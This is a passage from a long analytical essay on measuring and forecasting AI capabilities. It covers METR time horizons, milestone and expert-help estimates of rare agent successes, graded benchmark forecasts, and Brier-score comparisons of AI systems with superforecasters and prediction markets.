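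In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts its time horizon at 16 hours. METR posted a notice the same day saying that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A result near that limit is good evidence that a model can do most of METR's current tasks, but it tells us little about how much further the model's abilities extend.

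### Higher standards of success

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard. He argues that even if METR's tasks are too easy to measure Mythos at that level, they could still measure it at 80% or 95%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours.

However, a single curve is a weak basis for such figures. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the same slope has to fit both the easy and the hard tasks. If an agent starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, and its estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does as well as before on short ones. METR's limitations note recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

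The estimated time horizon also depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* takes into account that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length may have a lower chance on a task picked at random, because the very hard tasks pull down its average success rate. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, this analysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

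The analysis at first described METR's figure as ten times too high. METR staff replied that their method is already closer to picking tasks at random, because it fits the curve to all tasks of each length, easy and hard. The author then withdrew the claim that METR measures tasks of average difficulty. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the 5-minute figure was so low because the analysis treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Competent analysts can evidently disagree by a factor of ten or more about an 80% horizon from the same runs.

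METR does not give a 99% horizon. The illustrative curve above would put it at about 71 seconds, but that figure is calculated from an assumed shape, not measured. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

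### Tidy tasks, and training on similar ones

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls many of them extremely unrealistic, drawing on the original paper's list of ways they differ from real work. A program can score every task. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

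Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make a task "messy", such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

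This partly answers Witkin, since it suggests that messiness lowers the horizon more than it changes the trend, at least for tasks with up to 8 of the features. METR did not test work as messy as writing a research paper. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. The effect is hard to judge because the errors could go either way. METR says that top engineers would be faster than its testers, so using their times would lower the horizons. The times also depend on how well people know the code. When METR took some real problems from its own software, outside contractors needed much longer to fix them than the staff who maintained the code, and agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A four-hour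 horizon is therefore closer to four hours of work by a capable new hire than by someone who already knows the project.

AI companies may also train their models on tasks like METR's. The topics of many of the tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that a company could buy or generate similar problems. It does not accuse any company of doing this to raise its models' time horizons. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and machine learning, which is enough to make the training material resemble METR's tasks.

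METR largely accepts this. If a program can grade a task, a company can use that task in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard. The score still describes what the agent did on METR's tasks, and the skill may well be real. But it becomes riskier to assume that the agent would do as well on work that companies find harder to turn into training tasks.

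### From scores to a trend

The long-run trend is more dependable than any one horizon. Horizons have grown from seconds to many hours, so an error that doubles or halves one of them barely changes the slope of a line through all of them. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, each way of treating the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although stronger testers on the harder tasks could still have biased the estimate. METR's enlarged task set, combined with older results for the earliest models, gave the same doubling time as the original set, about 196 days.

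The choice of tasks matters more over shorter periods. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task set and 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. There is therefore good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially, but weaker evidence of how much that growth has recently sped up.

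*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic doubt that the exponential trend might be a product of the method. Its author reproduced the trend using only each model's overall score, the task lengths and an assumed slope of 0.7. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that she still got an exponential trend when she replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one. Another reader estimated horizons without assuming a particular curve and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The author came to think the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

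The METR employee's own explanation was that task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a doubling scale while models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate, so small gains in score become large gains in horizon. Another reader pointed out that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% overall, while Opus 4.5's horizon was about double GPT-5's and triple o3's.

Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows that Opus 4.5 was twice as capable as GPT-5. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found evidence of unequal steps in METR's data. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier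 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are ten-fold increases.

Extending the trend into the future takes a further assumption about its shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of growth to the enlarged task set. All four matched the past about equally well, but they gave very different dates for two distant milestones:

| Assumed growth | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
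|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Steadily accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Flexible power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

One of the original paper's authors replied that METR has results going back to 2019, and that some of these curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. The analyst added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The analyst also warns that the analysis gives date ranges that are too narrow, because it treats human times as exact.

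Even if the doubling time stays constant, the projected date for a one-month time horizon depends heavily on which years are used to estimate that doubling time. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes is about five doublings short of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Five doublings take 2.7 years at 196 days each, or 1.2 years at 89 days each. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, estimated that horizons had recently been growing ten-fold a year but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

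In METR's limitations note, the author stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the paper's straight-line projection of a one-month horizon in 2030, but he is much more cautious about faster-than-exponential growth. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

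### From the trend to real work

Horizons vary between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A task's length may not predict success within programming either. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on freelance software jobs and the price of each job, which should reflect the hours it takes. METR's author does not know why there was no correlation.

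METR's newest evaluations include more tasks that a program can't score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. The update added much longer tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgment, on which models were weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

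OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about real work. It estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's curve through each month's two figures gives a rough time horizon for this work. The calculation below places each group of tasks at its midpoint on a doubling scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer:

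| Month | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These numbers are very approximate, because two points aren't enough to test whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the 50% horizon in October was far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6, a model from February, reached on METR's tasks. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is a more familiar rate, but the 80% horizon hardly moved.

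Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion about high reliability. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the company's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Other people, not METR, made those projections by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

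Some of the overestimate also arises because METR timed contractors, who take longer than insiders to do the same work. Naam reports estimates that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than these contractors. Even correcting for the full factor of ten would leave the projections three or four times too long.

An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. Predicting how well an agent will do a particular job requires results from that kind of job, and a time horizon from METR's tasks is a poor substitute.

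## Predicting an agent's success before observing it

An evaluator sometimes has to predict an agent's success without having observed any, either because the agent has failed every attempt so far or because no company has built the model yet. People's predictions have often been badly wrong even for controlled tasks, which involve little world luck.

### When an agent has never succeeded

Suppose an agent fails a task 30 times in a row. Its score is zero, but its chance of success may be higher. An agent with a chance *p* of success fails *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

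$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent fails all 30 of its runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence, so it might still succeed almost one time in ten. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning to find how many failures in a row would rule out a given success rate. Ruling out 10% takes 29 failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

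An error bar can hide the effect of luck. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes a simulated task with an exact success rate of 1 in 70, on which 256 runs produced no successes. The probability of that was about 2.5%. The researchers had estimated their uncertainty by redrawing the recorded results at random. This gave an error bar of zero width, because redrawing can't produce a success that isn't in the record. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that allows for unseen successes, extended up to 1.48%, just high enough to include the true rate of 1.43%.

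Small chances of success matter most when the task is dangerous. If an agent could set up its own servers and acquire money once in a thousand attempts, someone who ran it thousands of times would probably see it succeed. Measuring that rate directly would take about 1,000 runs for each success, and one run can last hours.

### Multiplying the chances of milestones

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to use fewer runs to estimate a small chance of success. One is to divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. For each milestone, the evaluators set up the computer as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones, run the agent from there several times, and record how often it passes. Multiplying these rates gives the estimated chance of completing the whole task.

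If an agent passes each of four milestones 30% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. An evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would have a 44% chance of seeing no successes. Starting the agent 100 times at each milestone would give about 30 successes at each and reduce the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.25. The two methods would take a similar amount of work if each milestone takes about a quarter of the work of the whole task.

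*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) confirmed that milestones reduce the variance, but found that they make the estimate too low on many realistic tasks. Højmark and colleagues built ten tasks in programming, logic and arithmetic. Agents, mostly using GPT-4o, attempted each whole task and each milestone 100 times. When the team counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates agreed well with the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks.

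People usually care about whether the final answer is right. When the team counted only that, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. On a task about quantities of freon, for example, the agent gave the right final answer 91% of the time, while the estimate from the milestones was 56%. Agents often reached the answer by skipping a milestone or working in a different order, but the multiplication counts only the planned route. The method therefore suits tasks with only one plausible route. On dangerous tasks, underestimating an agent's success rate is worse than overestimating it.

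The estimate also depends on the solution from which each milestone starts. On the task where the method failed even under the strict rule, the agent passed the first milestone in seven of 100 attempts, and its solutions were poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second milestone started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The measured rate was 1%.

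Multiplication can also make a few tests look very informative. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. The reported upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700. At the same 97.5% level, 40 failures on the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above about 9%. Most of the difference comes from assuming that an agent must overcome four separate obstacles.

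*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

Both figures assume that the agent can't skip milestones, that it does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, and that its attempts don't share a hidden cause. A shared cause can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose passing any of the four milestones depends only on whether a certain password works, and it works in 30% of cases. The agent would pass each milestone 30% of the time in separate tests. Multiplying those rates would predict a 0.8% chance of completing the whole task, but the agent would complete it 30% of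 the time.

### Counting an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues' other method is for milestones that an agent never passes alone. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the evaluators rank them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received, measured in bits. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success.

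The expert method counts one bit of help even when the expert picks the agent's first suggestion, so the estimate falls with every step, however easy. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks had eight trivial steps, in which the agent submitted the number 1, doubled it, submitted the result, and so on. The agent completed the task 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, the result of halving eight times (1/2⁸). Adding easy steps to an easy task can give it the same number of bits as a hard one, so no formula can convert bits into a reliable success rate. Højmark and colleagues found that the expert method underestimated success even more severely than the milestone method did.

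One proposed method is to have an expert record what share of the agent's proposed actions would make progress, and then multiply those shares. This gave a predicted success rate of 98% on the doubling task, but only 24% on the freon task, where the agent passed every milestone in order 58% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues could check these estimates against directly measured success rates because their agents succeeded often enough. Checking an estimate of 1 in 2,700 this way would take thousands of runs. The methods are therefore hardest to test on the rare successes that Phuong and colleagues designed them for.

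### Scores of models that do not exist yet

Forecasts of a future model's score are easier to check, because the forecaster only has to wait for the result. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compares six forecasting methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The other four use the date or the computation to predict a general measure of ability, then predict the score from that measure.

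They tried two general measures, Elo ratings and PC-1. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's results across several benchmarks. All six approaches use an S-shaped curve to produce the final benchmark score, so forecasts can't exceed the maximum.

To test the approaches, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each approach to the earlier models and predicted the best scores among the later ones. These were the typical errors, in percentage points:

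| Starting from | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The forecasts about agents used release date and Elo. This approach had come second in the backtest, but it was used because almost every leading model had an Elo rating, whereas companies had mostly stopped publishing their training compute. The backtest was only a partial check because its six benchmarks consisted of questions and short instructions, not agent tasks. Some of its test periods also lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

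The paper predicted that by early 2026 ordinary agents would solve about 55% of SWE-bench Verified (54% elsewhere in the paper) and well-equipped ones about 85% (87% elsewhere). Ordinary agents were those run in the paper's own simple harness, which had three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The choice of harness already made a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this one and 62% in the best public one.

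A survey by the forecasting site AI Digest asked similar questions at about the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of its 421 respondents with the best scores reached by the end of 2025. The same results provide a test of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for well-equipped agents:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
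|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 85–87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Pimpale and colleagues had only one forecast for it, based on agents that METR had made little effort to improve, which makes the comparison less fair to them. The final score of 1.13 also covers only five of the seven tasks.

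Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was four to six points too high, a good result given how much the best agents improved that year. The 55% forecast is harder to check because it applies to one deliberately simple harness, while the best published scores come from better-equipped agents. Their Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. They had warned that they might underestimate progress because almost all their data came from models that predated new methods of training for lengthy reasoning. This may explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

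They had also expected agents to match the human score on RE-Bench around December 2026, but agents did so about a year sooner. The result still fell within their 95% interval, but this was easy because the interval spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey, although she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. On 14 January 2026 she published new predictions on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. She forecast a higher figure because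 growth seemed to have sped up.

METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published the month after her forecast, Cotra called her predictions for software "much too conservative" and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them.

This was a big revision to make after one noisy result. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. But Cotra also had evidence besides the 12-hour figure. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She found it implausible that after ten more months of fast progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour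 tasks.

Neither number can be clearly tested, because both exceed the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure, and METR has since introduced longer tasks. Cotra expected this and noted that new tasks would somewhat change what the horizon measured. The change could be large, since GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR previously expanded the task set. A horizon of 30 hours on the new tasks might therefore be 20 or 45 hours on the old ones.

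Some of Cotra's other predictions have clearer results. She expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that it had reached 94% by September. She also named five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do, including writing from scratch a publishable paper for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, so that prediction was wrong, though Cotra had expected about one of the five to be wrong.

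### What a fair test of a forecaster needs

These forecasts were mostly too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench, so expecting faster or slower progress across the board would not have corrected them all. The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

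Luck in the tasks explains little of this uncertainty, since SWE-bench Verified had the same 500 problems at the end of 2025 as at the start. The uncertainty was about what companies would invent, how much they would spend and which skills they would train. Even complete control of a task gives an evaluator no control over these.

A forecast needs a date because new information can arrive quickly. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that its survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Forecasting 40% in early December was therefore a much bolder claim than forecasting it in January, yet both forecasts count equally in the median. A forecaster should also give probabilities, because readers can't tell from a single number how surprising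 a miss would be.

The forecaster and the people checking the result need to agree in advance on what counts as success. AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, included an erroneous graph of how METR's 80% time horizon would grow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that real horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model's central projection, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Whether the forecast was accurate or much too fast depends on which curve is graded. The scenario made a clearer prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%.

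A related problem is that forecasts of published scores depend on what companies will disclose as well as what agents can do. Some survey respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores.

Comparing a forecast with a simple baseline shows how much the forecaster's judgment adds. The simplest baseline assumes no change. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had already scored 71.7%, so predicting no change would have been wrong by 9.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the survey median. On OSWorld, predicting no change would have been wrong by 48 points, compared with less than 13 for the median. The survey was therefore very useful for OSWorld but barely useful for SWE-bench Verified. Because the field improves every year, a trend line is a harder baseline to beat. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, predicting scores from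 release dates alone had a typical error of 12.5 points, and adding Elo reduced it by only three points.

Finally, a fair test needs many cases, because five predictions are too few to reliably tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would be able to do each of five other things by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party. If she was right about those chances, and the predictions were independent, at least four of the five would come true about 74% of the time. If each had a 50% chance instead, at least four would still come true about 19% of the time.

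*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* comes closer to a fair test. In 2022, 169 superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and subject experts made predictions on topics including AI, climate and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI.

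Forecasts for several benchmarks in the same year are not independent, because better training in reasoning can raise scores in coding, mathematics and security together. Forecasts from different years provide better evidence. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project and AI Digest invited people to repeat the exercise, which will add a second year of results.

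## Scoring AI forecasts of real events

An AI model that forecasts an election does not influence who wins, so the score of any single forecast depends a lot on luck in how events turn out. Even so, the methods for scoring forecasts are better developed than those for most other tests of AI. Weather forecasters needed a way to grade statements such as "a 70% chance of rain", and in 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published the score that many tests of AI forecasters now use.

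### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Evaluators average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25.

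Suppose an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster states the probability *p*. The forecaster's average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term *q*(1 − *q*) on the right-hand side comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecast can reduce it. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average and saying 80% scores 0.22. Saying 60% also scores 0.22, so hedging worsens the average score as much as exaggerating by the same amount. Forecasters who don't know the true chance get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

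Counting correct predictions doesn't have this property. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark, gives the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60% and another says 100%. Both predict the event will happen, so both are right 60% of the time, but their average Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. In a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, the answer to 33% of the yes-or-no questions was yes. Someone who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and had a Brier score of about 0.22, but could have known nothing about the individual questions. That score means little, even if it sounds better than guessing, unless we know how predictable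 the questions were.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The gap between 0.21 and 0.22 is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. The forecaster who said 80% scores 0.05 better than the other if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't. That forecaster therefore gets the better score on 70% of the questions but does worse overall because of the other 30%.

The difference between the two scores averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092/√*n*, so 0.01 equals two standard errors when *n* is about 340. With that many questions, an evaluator has only about an even chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 680 questions.

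These numbers assume that both forecasters answer the same questions, so a surprising result worsens both scores and largely cancels out when they are compared. If each forecaster answered a separate set, they would need about 4,400 questions each, because one set might happen to contain more surprises. They would need even more if some questions were harder than others.

The questions also have to be independent. Prophet Arena's 2025 results covered 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, but these came from only 1,367 events. One event might be a basketball championship, with a proposition for each team. Since only one team can win, a forecaster who is wrong about the winner is also wrong about at least one other team. Yang and colleagues average the scores within each event first, so an event with 30 propositions counts no more than an event with one.

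A rough formula for the number of independent questions that a set is worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

where *m* is the number of questions in each linked group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 340 questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only about 92 independent ones. Metaculus gives some linked questions less weight for this reason. But links can also run between events that look separate, such as AI's scores on different benchmarks.

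### Choosing questions and preventing leaks

A model's training data or web search results may contain the outcome of a past event. The simplest protection is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX do this, but they differ in where their questions come from and what they use for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the other half from databases of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that superforecasters were more accurate than the best models at the time.

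Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Prophet Arena uses these prices as its baseline. Yang and colleagues add 20 events a day and give every model the same news and prices, so that differences in search skill don't affect the comparison. They discard forecasts made in the last three hours before a result because those forecasts mainly test access to breaking news. About 76% of the events in their 2025 results were sports.

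*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with new questions each week for agents that search for their own evidence. The two hardest of its four levels, which have open-ended questions, make up 70% of the overall score, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). FutureX grades answers, not probabilities, so it can't distinguish a cautious forecaster from an overconfident one who gives the same answer.

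Late answers can undermine these protections. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) left three models out of its ForecastBench results because they had run after the deadline, when a search could have found the outcomes.

Market prices cause a different problem because they give the model somebody else's forecast, though not the answer. In ForecastBench, the questions from forecasting platforms come with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses how much this price helps, using an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 70.9 by copying it. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market's skill more than the model's.

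### Models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for up-to-date evidence. On questions from forecasting platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

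This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so a gap at least as large would be quite likely if the system and the superforecasters were equally good. Having too little data can also keep a test from detecting a real difference. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and only 57 of their questions from forecasting platforms had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison lacks the advantage of both groups sharing the same luck.

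The institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. A result of zero means matching the market, and lower is better. Dominus calculated −0.022 for Cassi and −0.017 for the superforecasters. The gap of 0.005 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, about 0.017 in each direction.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a human record from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The published index is especially easy to misread because it changes with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because harder questions had lowered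 everyone's index. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Early rankings can also change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions generated from databases. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that by April, after more questions had been resolved, only one of the four was still ahead. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

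Metaculus has a better design for comparing people with AI. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their strong records, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks ten bots for a team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts.

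For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for what happened divided by the Pro team's. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest score:

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% interval |
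|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. Although the summer average is nearer zero, its interval is wider than the spring one, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are close. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be luck, but the change between the two 2026 seasons could easily be luck.

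In spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions but had almost the same overall score as the bots, because the bots often won by larger margins. The number of questions a forecaster wins is therefore a poor guide to the overall result, as in the example of the 70% and 80% forecasts. Individually, though, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots took first, second and fifth place in September 2026. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about the next four months. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions, but the evidence that they are better is much weaker.

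### Models against markets

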